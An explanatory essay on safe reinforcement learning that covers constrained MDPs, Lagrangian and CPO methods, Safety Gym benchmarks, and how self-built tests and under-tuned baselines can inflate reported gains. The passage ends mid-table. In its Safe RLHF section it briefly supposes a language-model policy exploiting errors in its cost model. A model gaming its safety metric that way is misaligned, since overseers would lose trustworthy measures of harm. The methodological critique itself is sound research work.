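# Self-constructed benchmarks in safe reinforcement learning and the credibility of reported gains

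## How safe reinforcement learning is defined and scored

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) adds a second number that measures harm, and the aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping harm below a limit. Researchers develop it with robots, vehicles and power grids in mind, where a learner's mistakes could injure people or break equipment, but they still do most of the training in simulation.

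A paper on a new safe RL method usually compares it with several older methods trained on the same simulated task, and reports that the new one causes less harm, earns more reward, or both. Often the same team invented the method, built or picked the task, set the limit on harm and configured the older methods. It is hard to judge whether the gain is real or a by-product of those choices without knowing exactly what the numbers measure.

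### A robot, a goal and eight hazards

The *agent* is the learner, and the *environment* is the simulated task it acts in, including the rules that assign reward and harm. Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of safe RL environments, includes a standard example, documented on its *Goal* page. A small robot that can turn and drive forwards or backwards is placed on an open floor with a marked goal. At difficulty level 1, the floor also has eight hazards, which are circles the robot can drive through but should not, and one vase, which it may knock over without penalty. The robot perceives these objects through 48 simulated range-sensor readings, 16 each for the goal, the hazards and the vase.

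At every time step the agent picks an action. Its *policy* is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns the current sensor readings into a probability for each possible action. The step then yields a reward

$$r_t = \beta\,(D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}})$$

where the two distances are those between robot and goal before and after the step, and β is a scaling constant. Reaching the goal adds a bonus, and a new goal appears elsewhere on the floor. The distance terms cancel from one step to the next, so driving from a distance of 2 to a distance of 0.3 earns 1.7β by any route. A detour loses no reward in itself. It does lose time, and the episode ends after 1,000 steps, so a robot that cuts straight through the hazards can reach more goals than one that steers around them.

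*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced this task as part of a suite called Safety Gym. The task measures harm separately from reward, giving each step a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode's *return* is its total reward, and its *cost* is the sum of its step costs. An episode cost of 40 therefore means that the robot spent 40 of its 1,000 steps inside a hazard.

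### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model for such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function and a cost limit d. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy π and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected episode cost. The problem is then

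$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

and a policy is *feasible* if its average cost is at or below d. A CMDP can have several cost functions with a limit for each, but Ray and colleagues folded every kind of harm into one.

The simulated physics does not determine the limit d. Ray and colleagues deliberately left it for the human designer to choose instead of building it into the environments, and used d = 25 in their own experiments. This limit allows unsafe behaviour on 2.5% of the steps in the robot task.

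A limit on expected total cost restricts only the average across episodes. If the limit is 25, a policy that produces nine episodes with zero cost and a tenth with a cost of 250 counts as feasible. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ways to write a safety constraint, and the expected total is one of the looser ones. Stricter versions require the total to stay under the limit in every episode with probability 1, or require each step to be safe. The expected total is popular largely because it has the same mathematical form as the return. The value of "reward plus λ times cost" equals the value of the reward plus λ times the value of the cost, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can handle both.

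Designers set a constraint rather than subtract a fixed penalty for each unsafe step because nobody knows in advance which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, it maximised reward but incurred massive safety costs, and with a weight of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. A designer can check a limit such as "at most 25 unsafe steps", but must still decide what counts as unsafe. Ray and colleagues concede that a badly designed cost function leaves the agent as unsafe as a badly designed reward would. In response, they conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Their experiments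 do not test this conjecture.

### Lagrangian methods

The most common way to train for a CMDP is to let the penalty weight adjust itself. A Lagrangian method subtracts the excess cost from the return with a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The policy moves so as to raise L, and the multiplier moves so as to lower it. One round of training goes as follows.

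1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average cost.
2. Raise λ if that cost is above d, and lower it if the cost is below d.
3. Improve the policy a little on the combined objective $J_r - \lambda J_c$.

In the plain version, the change in λ is proportional to the violation:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c - d)\bigr)$$

Here η is the multiplier's learning rate. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) also divide the objective in the third step by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not make the policy's steps too large. Reward and cost then get equal weight at λ = 1, while at λ = 4 reward gets 20% of the weight and cost gets 80%.

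Their main point concerns the update of λ itself. The plain rule adds up all past violations, which control engineers know as *integral* control, and integral control on its own tends to overshoot and swing back. Their PID-Lagrangian method computes the multiplier from three terms:

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\ K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D\, \partial\bigr)$$

- The proportional term uses the current violation, $\Delta = J_c - d$.
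- The integral term uses the running sum of violations, $I \leftarrow \max(0, I + \Delta)$.
- The derivative term uses the latest rise in cost, $\partial = \max(0, J_c - J_{c,\text{prev}})$, and is zero when the cost falls.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Let d = 25, η = $K_I$ = 0.02, $K_P$ = 0.02 and $K_D$ = 0.01, and suppose four successive batches have average costs of 65, 45, 20 and 24. In a real run the costs would depend on the multiplier, but here they are the same for both methods to make the arithmetic easy to compare. The plain rule starts from λ = 0. The first update gives 0 + 0.02 × 40 = 0.80, the second 0.80 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.20, and the third 1.20 − 0.02 × 5 = 1.10.

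| Update | Average cost | Plain λ | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | PID λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 45 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.10 | −0.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 24 | 1.08 | −0.02 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.10 |

The integral column equals the plain multiplier because setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero turns the PID rule back into the plain one. At update 3 the policy is safe, yet the plain multiplier is higher than it was at update 1, when the cost was 65. This excess penalty pushes the cost lower than necessary and sacrifices return. λ then falls slowly until the cost exceeds the limit again, and the cycle repeats. The PID multiplier is high when the violation is large and has more than halved by update 3. Part of its first value is an artefact, because the algorithm starts with a previous cost of zero and the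 first batch therefore counts as a rise of 65. At update 4 the cost is still under the limit but rising. The plain multiplier keeps falling, while the PID multiplier rises before the cost exceeds the limit again.

Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments with the plain method. Raising η made the swings smaller, but at high values the penalty jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, which cut the return. Adding a proportional term reduced total violations over a wide range of η in the four environments where they tested this, using four training runs per point. On a demanding task with a four-legged robot, it reduced violations while keeping the return high.

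Constants such as η and $K_P$ are *hyperparameters*, settings that a person chooses before training starts. Their values vary considerably between papers. Stooke and colleagues mostly used $K_P$ values of 0.25 and 1, and the software library SafePO uses 0.1. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.0001 and switches off the derivative term. These values are not directly comparable, because Spoor and colleagues also rescale the reward and cost gradients against each other, which changes the effect of a given multiplier. Even so, the label "PID-Lagrangian" in a results table is not enough to identify which algorithm was run.

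### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), proposed by Achiam and colleagues, computes a new multiplier at every update instead of carrying one over. Each update searches a *trust region*, the set of policies whose action probabilities diverge from the current policy's by less than a small number δ on average, for the policy with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is at or below d. CPO treats return and cost as linear in the network's parameters and the divergence as quadratic, so this problem takes little compute to solve. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. If no policy in the trust region appears feasible, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. CPO's appeal is that it offers a guarantee at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method promises feasibility only at the end of training.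 Achiam and colleagues proved that an exact update cannot push the cost above d by more than $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where γ discounts future costs and ε is the largest average extra cost, over all states, that the new policy's next action brings. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, both common settings, it comes to about 1,400ε, while the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 if a step costs at most 1. Once ε passes roughly 0.07, the bound is higher than any cost the policy could incur, so in practice keeping the cost within the limit depends on the approximations and the line search.

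### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Before 2019 each group chose its own test environments, which made methods hard to compare. Ray and colleagues gave this as their reason for building Safety Gym. The suite combines three robots with three tasks. Point is the simple robot described above, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with twelve controls. In Goal the robot moves to a series of positions, in Button it presses the highlighted button among several, and in Push it moves a box to a target. Each of the nine combinations comes at three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and is used for debugging, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many, so levels 1 and 2 together provide 18 constrained environments. The unsafe elements include hazards, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random at the start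 of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a path.

Safety Gym provides a fixed set of 18 tests, but the same software also makes it easy for anyone to build new environments by combining robots, tasks and unsafe elements. The user decides for each kind of element whether touching it counts as a cost.

Ray and colleagues ran five algorithms on the suite as *baselines*, existing methods to which later authors can compare new ones. Two of them, PPO and TRPO, are ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms that ignore the cost signal. They earned high returns with costs well over the limit, which confirmed that the tasks are not safe by default. Two more were Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The fifth, CPO, was so much worse than the Lagrangian methods at staying within the cost limit that the results contradicted the original CPO paper. Each algorithm was run three times,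 each time with a different *seed*, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial network weights and the floor layouts. Ray and colleagues set the hyperparameters by hand and warned that the results do not show the best that each class of algorithm can do, which matters when other papers cite the numbers as the level to beat.

Safety Gym depended on a software link to its physics simulator that lost support after 2021. Spoor and colleagues call its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), one of the most widely used benchmarks in safe RL. It keeps the three robots and three tasks and adds two single-agent robots, a racing car and an "ant". It also adds circle-running and speed-limited running tasks, environments in which the agent sees only camera images, and environments with several agents. The companion library SafePO supplies 16 algorithms, again with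 a cost limit of 25. Ji and colleagues also adjusted the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots because both oscillated too much. Scores on the Point robot's Goal task in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium therefore come from slightly different environments and are not directly comparable.

### Three measures and a ranking rule

Safety Gym scores a training run on three numbers:

- the average return of the policy, read at the end of training;
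- the average episode cost of the policy, read at the same point;
- the *cost rate*, which is the sum of all costs over the whole of training divided by the total number of steps.

The cost rate accounts for harm during training, which matters for physical machines because a method can cause a lot of harm before it reaches a safe policy. With episodes of 1,000 steps and d = 25, a run whose average episode cost over all of training is within the limit has a cost rate of at most 0.025. Ray and colleagues admit that the measure has gaps. A run that alternates between episode costs of 0 and 50 gets the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, and in a very long run, low costs later can offset high costs at the start.

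Ray and colleagues rank agents in two stages. Every infeasible agent ranks below every feasible one, whatever its return. Between two feasible agents with the same amount of training, one *dominates* if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and strictly better on one of them. A final cost further below the limit does not improve an agent's rank. They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost makes a system no safer in any useful sense.

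The rule often leaves two feasible agents unranked. Averaged over all 18 environments and relative to unconstrained PPO, the Lagrangian version of TRPO had a return of 0.331 and a cost rate of 0.265, compared with 0.240 and 0.245 for the Lagrangian version of PPO. Both were approximately feasible. TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return but also a higher cost rate during training, so neither dominates.

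Now take three invented agents with d = 25.

| Agent | Final return | Final cost | Cost rate | Feasible at d = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 26 | 0.040 | no |
| B | 15 | 24 | 0.045 | yes |
| C | 12 | 10 | 0.030 | yes |

Agent A ranks last because of one unsafe step per thousand, even though its return is 60% higher than B's and twice C's. B and C are not ranked against each other, since B has the higher return and C the lower cost rate. All three agents have cost rates above 0.025, so they exceeded the limit on average over training, and "feasible" describes only the policy at the end.

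Suppose a paper proposes method B, compares it with baseline A, and correctly reports that "B satisfies the constraint and A does not." This means only that, in this environment, with these hyperparameters and over these seeds, B's average final cost was within the limit of 25 and A's was not. B had more unsafe steps during training, 45 per episode against A's 40, although a reader could easily take the sentence to mean that B is the safer way to train a robot. If the limit were 30, both methods would satisfy the constraint with the same results, and A would dominate B because it has the higher return and the lower cost rate.

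## What counts as a self-constructed benchmark, and how common it is

A self-constructed benchmark is a test environment or configuration that a research team makes or alters and uses to produce evidence for its own method. The definition excludes environments built by teams that propose no method, since those teams have no method of their own to favour. It also excludes another group's environment used with its published settings. A team testing its method there can still be careless or lucky, but it did not design the test.

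An environment counts as altered here if someone has changed anything that affects the scores of all methods in it: the layout, the reward, the cost signal, the episode length, or the cost limit its makers used. Safety Gym's Goal task is therefore unaltered at its makers' limit of d = 25 but altered at d = 5, even though the robot and the floor stay the same. This rule is strict, since Safety Gym leaves the limit open, but changing the limit alone was enough to reverse the ranking of the invented agents A and B above.

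Whether a benchmark counts as self-constructed depends on the method being tested. "Constrained Policy Optimization" introduced both the CPO method and Circle, a circle-running task, so Circle is self-constructed for CPO. When other researchers use Circle to test a later method, it is an ordinary public benchmark.

### How much the authors control

Researchers have the most control over a benchmark when they build a new simulator. Dalal and colleagues (2018) proposed Safety Layer, which corrects each action just before the agent carries it out, and tested it on new environments with balls and spaceships. Nobody had published scores on these environments before, so readers could not tell whether a baseline's poor result was typical or the result of a poor setup.

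Readers can check more of the results when a benchmark adds a constraint to a standard task. In 2020, Zhang, Vuong and Ross introduced FOCOPS, a method that updates the policy with simpler mathematics than CPO. For their benchmark, they added a speed limit to simulated walking robots that researchers had used for years. Readers can compare the returns without the limit to older results, but there are no older results for the costs.

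A custom configuration of a public environment is the easiest kind of self-constructed benchmark to overlook. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested driving methods in MetaDrive, a public driving simulator, at twice the traffic density of the original paper. They disclose this in one sentence, but their results table is labelled only "MetaDrive". Their numbers are not directly comparable with MetaDrive results obtained at the original density.

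A benchmark paper that also proposes a method is a special case because of its publication type. Readers tend to treat benchmark papers as neutral evaluations, but such a paper includes its own method in the comparison.

### Two benchmark papers that enter their own method

SafeRL-Kit is a software toolkit for safe driving research. It contains four existing methods and a new one, Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO). EPO replaces the adaptive multiplier of a Lagrangian method with a fixed weight κ that applies only above the limit. In simplified form, it maximises

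$$J_r(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\bigl(0,\ J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

If κ is at least as large as the best Lagrange multiplier, this problem has the same solutions as the constrained one, and it has no multiplier that could oscillate.

Zhang and colleagues compared the five methods on two tasks, with five seeds each. In SpeedLimit, which they modelled on the FOCOPS task, a race car earns reward for driving forwards and incurs a cost at every step above 1.5 metres per second. EPO had the highest return, 685, and the lowest episode cost, 5.4. The Lagrangian method had the next-lowest cost, 7.3, with a return of 566. Feasible Actor-Critic, a Lagrangian variant with a separate multiplier for each state, had a cost of 7.8 and a return of 632.

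On MetaDrive, EPO had no such lead, even with the doubled traffic, which may have made the task harder. It reached the destination in 73% of episodes at a cost of 4.3, while Feasible Actor-Critic managed 68% at a cost of 3.3, and the confidence intervals overlap on both measures. The EPO paper also changed two of the competing methods. It trained Safety Layer's cost model during the run instead of beforehand, and it removed a rule that ended an episode at the first unsafe step from Recovery RL, a method with a separate rescue policy. The paper explains both changes, and the second may well have helped Recovery RL, since the original rule reportedly kept agents from learning to drive.

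A year later, the same five researchers and a sixth extended the toolkit to six tasks and used it to test a different method, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2023). USL first trains a policy with the same fixed penalty as EPO. Then, each time the policy proposes an action, USL makes up to 20 small adjustments to lower the predicted future cost, and the robot carries out the result.

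The 2023 paper also tests the first stage alone, which is essentially EPO. On SpeedLimit, now with a four-legged robot in place of the race car, the first stage broke the speed limit on 5.05% of steps, compared with 0.63% for the full method. The 2022 paper had reported almost zero cost for EPO on SpeedLimit. The two findings are compatible because the robots differ, but the toolkit's recommended method changed from one paper to the next.

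The six tasks come from or imitate other groups' suites. Zhang and colleagues gave them all the same 0-or-1 cost per step as Safety Gym, plus a single threshold close to zero. USL's final policy had the lowest share of unsafe steps on five of the six. On the Safety Gym task, however, its return was 6.36, while the other methods' returns ranged from 9.66 to 13.65. The paper's summary that USL achieves "higher or competitive returns" does not fit that task.

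The ranking also depends on the cost limit. The Lagrangian method earned a return of 12.28 on the Safety Gym task, with 2.47% of its steps unsafe. If episodes last the usual 1,000 steps, that is 24.7 unsafe steps per episode, just within the limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues used. By their ranking rule, both methods would be feasible and neither would dominate, because the Lagrangian method has nearly twice the return and USL had fewer unsafe steps during training. A limit near zero is reasonable for driving, where a single collision is too many, but it also suits a method designed for near-zero cost.

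Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), an outside group, later rebuilt USL on a different underlying algorithm and ran it on new tasks and robots for *GUARD*, a benchmark that proposes no method of its own. They found that USL earned satisfactory rewards but learned only "mediocre safe policies". Because both the algorithm and the tasks changed, it is unclear whether this result reflects a weakness of USL or a poor fit with the new algorithm. The paper also contradicts itself, crediting USL and Safety Layer in one passage with better cost reduction than the Lagrangian methods and CPO, but later ranking the pair last for safety.

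### Benchmarks without a method, and shared authors

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces eight tasks that run on graphics processors and evaluates seven existing safe RL methods on them. It proposes no new method, and the two strongest performers in its summary, P3O and FOCOPS, came from other groups. One of the seven, a simple variant that subtracts cost from reward, comes from an earlier paper by Tomilin, but *CRAX* does not promote it. The researchers have an interest in showing that their environments are fast and worth using, but they have no stake in which method wins, which would matter more for the credibility of a safety claim.

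The definition is harder to apply when only some authors overlap. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both Safety Gym and the PID-Lagrangian paper that used it a year later. SafeDreamer, a 2023 method that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, shares most of its authors with Safety-Gymnasium, its main benchmark. Strictly speaking, both cases fit the definition. They are less concerning than a new simulator because the environments were public and other groups could run their own methods on them. Still, people who have built a task have an advantage because they know which settings make agents fail there. Such cases should be counted separately, since grouping them with new simulators would exaggerate the problem.

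### Safe RLHF

The definition should also work outside robotics. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model towards answers that people prefer. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues at Peking University asked annotators to judge which of two answers was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. The group trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements, then trained the language model against both with a Lagrangian method.

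In CMDP terms, the environment consists of the prompts and the two models that score the answers, one for reward and one for cost. The same group produced both models and the method, which gave it as much control as building a new simulator would. Dai and colleagues had a good reason to do this, since no public environment of this kind existed for language models. They released the data and models, so others can test rival methods on them. They also had people and OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the final answers. This is a safeguard because a policy that merely exploited errors in the cost model would have no particular advantage with judges who never used that model, although the group still chose the prompts and the definition of harm.

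### The argument against reported gains

Critics of self-constructed benchmarks can build their case on four premises, and different evidence would refute each one.

1. *Authors often test their methods on environments that they made or altered.* A count over a representative set of papers would refute this if most main claims rested on other groups' environments with the published settings.
2. *The settings in those environments favour the authors' method.* This would fail if methods kept their lead when outsiders moved them to other tasks or changed the cost limit.
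3. *Baselines get less tuning than the new method.* Records of equal tuning budgets would refute this. So would experiments in which outsiders tuned the baselines harder and the gap stayed the same.
4. *Random variation and the choice of measure hide the difference between a real gain and an apparent one.* This would fail if the reported gaps were well outside the spread between seeds and held for return, final cost and cost rate alike.

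The argument holds even if one premise is false. Poorly tuned baselines inflate gains on public environments just as they do on self-constructed ones. Random variation sometimes helps the new method and sometimes hurts it, but it inflates published gains because authors and reviewers prefer results in which the new method does better.

Testing on a self-constructed environment lets researchers settle on settings that favour their method, and readers have no outside scores that would reveal this. The reported gains are not necessarily inflated, and inflation does not require bad faith. A researcher who designs a task while debugging a method will tend to discard versions on which the method does not learn, which looks like ordinary engineering at the time.

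Even if all four premises hold, they justify discounting reported gains on average, but they cannot establish that a particular paper's gain is false.

### What the counts cover

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many safe RL papers test on environments that their own authors made. Large surveys classify environments in other ways. For example, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) began with 2,183 papers on reinforcement learning environments in general. It classified the environments on seven dimensions, including the number of agents, what the agent can observe and how the reward works, but not on who built them.

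The closest evidence within safe RL comes from Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*. They searched six digital libraries for work from January 2017 to August 2022, found 418 distinct papers, and kept the 72 that dealt with safety or risk, proposed or extended a method, and tested it in at least one experiment. These 72 papers contain 168 experiments, with a median of two per paper, and 58 of them draw all their experiments from a single application domain, such as engineering or economics.

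Grid worlds, in which an agent moves between squares on a board, appear in 26 of the papers. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues report that most of these studies proposed their own grid. They identify only two recurring designs, a cliff and a frozen lake, and name eight papers that used one of them. The other 18, a quarter of all the papers, may have built their own grid. This figure is rough because some of the 18 could have borrowed a grid from a paper outside the survey, and some of the eight could have built another grid as well. The count also leaves out the 62 robot-control experiments, which the survey describes as diverse without tracing who designed them. The survey includes work on finance and omits CPO, so its set of papers is not ideal for this purpose.

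In their survey, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues encourage researchers to use shared tools such as Gymnasium, a standard library of environments, so that results are easier to compare. They also urge researchers to look beyond these tools, because the standard tasks are simple compared with real driving or medicine. Researchers who do so will often have to build their own benchmarks.

Another possible source is a review of safe robot learning by Brunke and colleagues, which charts how many studies released their simulations and code. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, cite that chart as evidence of "a distinct lack of open-source simulations and control implementations", but they do not repeat its numbers. The two papers share authors, including Brunke, so some of the researchers who reported the shortage also built a tool to address it. Availability is also an indirect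 sign of who built an environment. A simulation unavailable to others was probably built by the researchers who used it, but many self-constructed environments are public.

Other benchmark developers have commented on how the field tests its methods, but without giving numbers. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, wrote that researchers often assess safety in "small hand-crafted environments". Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, complained that many works "test only a tailored set of environments". These developers know the field well, but they had a reason to stress fragmented testing, since it is the usual justification for a new suite.

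The most detailed numbers come from a neighbouring field, deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, which covers tasks such as defending networks and finding software flaws. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025, chosen from 1,603 because they had appeared at leading venues or drawn many citations. Two reviewers judged every paper independently, agreed on 81.5% of the judgements, and settled unclear cases in favour of the paper being reviewed. The field mostly lacks standard environments, so researchers usually have to build one for each task, but the review does not count how many did.

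| Problem | Fully present | Partly present | Share of the 66 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 40.9% |
| Unclear whether the gain comes from the learned policy | 15 | 18 | 50.0% |
| Incomplete description of the environment | 4 | 35 | 59.1% |
| Incomplete hyperparameters | 21 | 24 | 68.2% |
| Weak analysis of variation between runs | 38 | 6 | 66.7% |

McFadden and colleagues also measured how much a simple environment can inflate an agent's results. They retrained a published system that looks for ways to inject commands into a website's database. Over 20 runs, it found 88.5% of the vulnerabilities on sites that did not filter user input and 41.1% on sites that did.

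In cybersecurity, where researchers normally build their own environments, half of a selective set of papers leave it unclear whether the method or the environment produced the gain. The review has no comparison group of papers that used shared environments, so it cannot show that home-made environments cause these problems. Safe RL also has more public suites than cybersecurity, so these problems could be less common there.

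The first premise therefore has moderate support. Self-constructed benchmarks are clearly common, and the survey of 72 papers suggests that as many as a quarter of papers may use them, counting grid worlds alone. No published figure supports the claim that most safe RL papers use them.

### Who built the tests of some well-known methods

The next table illustrates the definition with nine methods. It over-represents methods whose tests raise a question of authorship, so its proportions do not apply to the field as a whole. Only *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has no connection between method and environment. Its method carries knowledge about which actions to avoid from one task to another.

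| Method | Year | Main tests | Who made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2017 | Circle; Gather, in which a robot collects apples and avoids bombs | The authors, who adapted Gather from an earlier task |
| Safety Layer | 2018 | Ball and spaceship environments | The authors |
| Transferable domain priors | 2019 | A navigation grid, an island grid, Safety Gym | Three other groups |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2020 | Safety Gym | An earlier team with one author in common |
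| FOCOPS | 2020 | Walking robots with a speed limit; Circle | The authors added the speed limit; Circle comes from CPO |
| EPO | 2022 | SpeedLimit; MetaDrive | The authors rebuilt the first and doubled the traffic in the second |
| USL | 2023 | Six robot and driving tasks | Mostly other groups; the authors set the cost signal and threshold |
| Safe RLHF | 2023 | Prompts with a reward model and a cost model | The authors |
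| SafeDreamer | 2023 | Safety-Gymnasium | An earlier team with most authors in common |

Only three of these rows, Safety Layer, Safe RLHF and the domain priors, can be classified with a plain yes or no. In the other six, the authors altered part of the test or had helped to build it earlier. Any count of the practice needs to report each degree of self-construction separately, because the total depends heavily on whether a changed cost limit or a shared author qualifies.

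### Why researchers build their own tests

Researchers often build their own benchmark because no suitable task exists. Testing CPO required tasks with a separate cost signal, and Safety Gym did not offer a common set until two years later. Yuan and colleagues wanted to compare reinforcement learning with traditional controllers, which work from the equations of motion. The existing safety suites did not provide those equations, so Yuan's team built cart-pole and quadrotor simulations that do.

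Researchers sometimes build their own benchmark because the problem is new. Wainwright and Eckersley wanted to study side effects, the damage an agent does to its surroundings while pursuing an unrelated goal, and few environments for this existed. In other cases, the available tasks are too easy or too narrow. Zhang and colleagues doubled MetaDrive's traffic to make it more challenging, and Zhao and colleagues added drones and robot arms because Safety Gym had neither.

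These are good reasons to build an environment, but they don't explain why a paper would test its method only there, unless no existing task poses the problem. That explanation has become weaker for the standard problems of moving a robot around safely. Tomilin and colleagues list eight safety suites: two from 2019 or earlier, three from 2022 and 2023, and three from 2025 and 2026. Their list omits SafeLife, SafeRL-Kit and GUARD, so there are at least eleven.

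Many of these suites reuse tasks that began as one group's private test. Gronauer assembled 16 environments largely from tasks in earlier papers, including CPO's Circle and Gather. CRAX now includes a circle task and a speed-limit task. A self-constructed environment can become a fair public test once other groups adopt it and tune their methods on it. The growing supply of suites also lets researchers choose among eleven, each with many tasks, and report the tasks where their method does well. The definition does not cover this selection, because the researchers have not built or altered anything.

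## Baselines that were tuned less than the new method

Even when a research team uses a public environment at its published cost limit, it decides how much to tune each method. Every method needs a learning rate, a network size and many other hyperparameters, and changing just one can multiply the return. If the team tries many settings for its own method and few for a baseline, its results reflect the difference in tuning as well as any difference between the methods.

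A baseline is *under-tuned* if the team tried fewer settings for it than for the new method before reporting a result. If the team tried one setting for each, the baseline is not under-tuned, however badly it performs.

Under-tuning differs from a faulty implementation, which computes the method incorrectly and must be repaired rather than tuned. It also differs from the honest use of published defaults, the values that a method's inventors recommend. Readers can check these defaults, and the inventors may have tuned them thoroughly, but for their own tasks. If the new method is then tuned on the task at hand and the baseline is not, the tuning budgets are unequal even when the authors disclose everything.

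### What a larger budget buys

Suppose two methods are equally good: across all reasonable settings, their true performance has the same average and the same standard deviation s. True performance here means the average over an unlimited number of seeds. If performance follows a normal distribution and a team tries k random settings, the best of them lies above the average by

$$c_k\,s, \qquad c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

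where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

| Settings tried (k) | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best over a random setting | 0 | 1.16 s | 1.87 s | 2.51 s |

If returns across random hyperparameter settings are normally distributed with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, the best of 5 settings earns 18.5 on average and the best of 20 earns 20.6. A team that tries 20 settings for its own method and one for the baseline would, on average, report a 37% higher return for a method that is no better. With five settings for the baseline, the apparent advantage shrinks to 11%. Real returns rarely follow a normal distribution, and researchers start from an educated guess, so these figures only indicate the rough size of the effect.

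The gain from extra tuning is reproducible, because another team that reruns the chosen setting will get the same result. But it is a mistake to credit that gain to the method, since it came from the search over settings.

Another part of the gain is illusory. A team cannot observe true performance, only an average over a few seeds, which contains a random error with standard deviation e. The setting with the highest score is therefore often one that had lucky seeds. If the team reports the same score that it used to choose the setting, the expected values above the average are

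$$\text{reported: } c_k\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad \text{true: } \frac{c_k\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

With 20 settings and e = s, the reported gain is 2.64 s and the true gain is 1.32 s, so half the reported gain disappears when someone reruns the chosen setting with new seeds. Without the noise, the team would have chosen a better setting, 1.87 s above the average.

Choosing the best of several settings can produce an apparent gain even if the settings make no difference. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a standard algorithm, DQN, 250 times with one setting on a pole-balancing task. About 70% of the runs failed, with returns around 20, and the other 30% reached about 250, for a mean of roughly 89. If 20 settings all behaved this way and each were run with three seeds, there would be a 99% chance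 that at least one setting had two or more successful runs, and so an average of 173 or higher. For a baseline with a single setting, the chance would be 22%.

### How often few-seed tuning gets the order wrong

Patterson and colleagues also measured how often tuning with few seeds leads to a wrong ranking of algorithms. They used four algorithms and six small control tasks without safety constraints. They tried 48 settings for each of the two neural-network algorithms and 72 for each of the two simpler ones, with 250 runs per setting and task, and treated the resulting order of the algorithms as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing small samples from these runs and tuning every algorithm separately on each task. The table gives the share of simulated papers with a wrong order.

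| Task | 3 runs per setting | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

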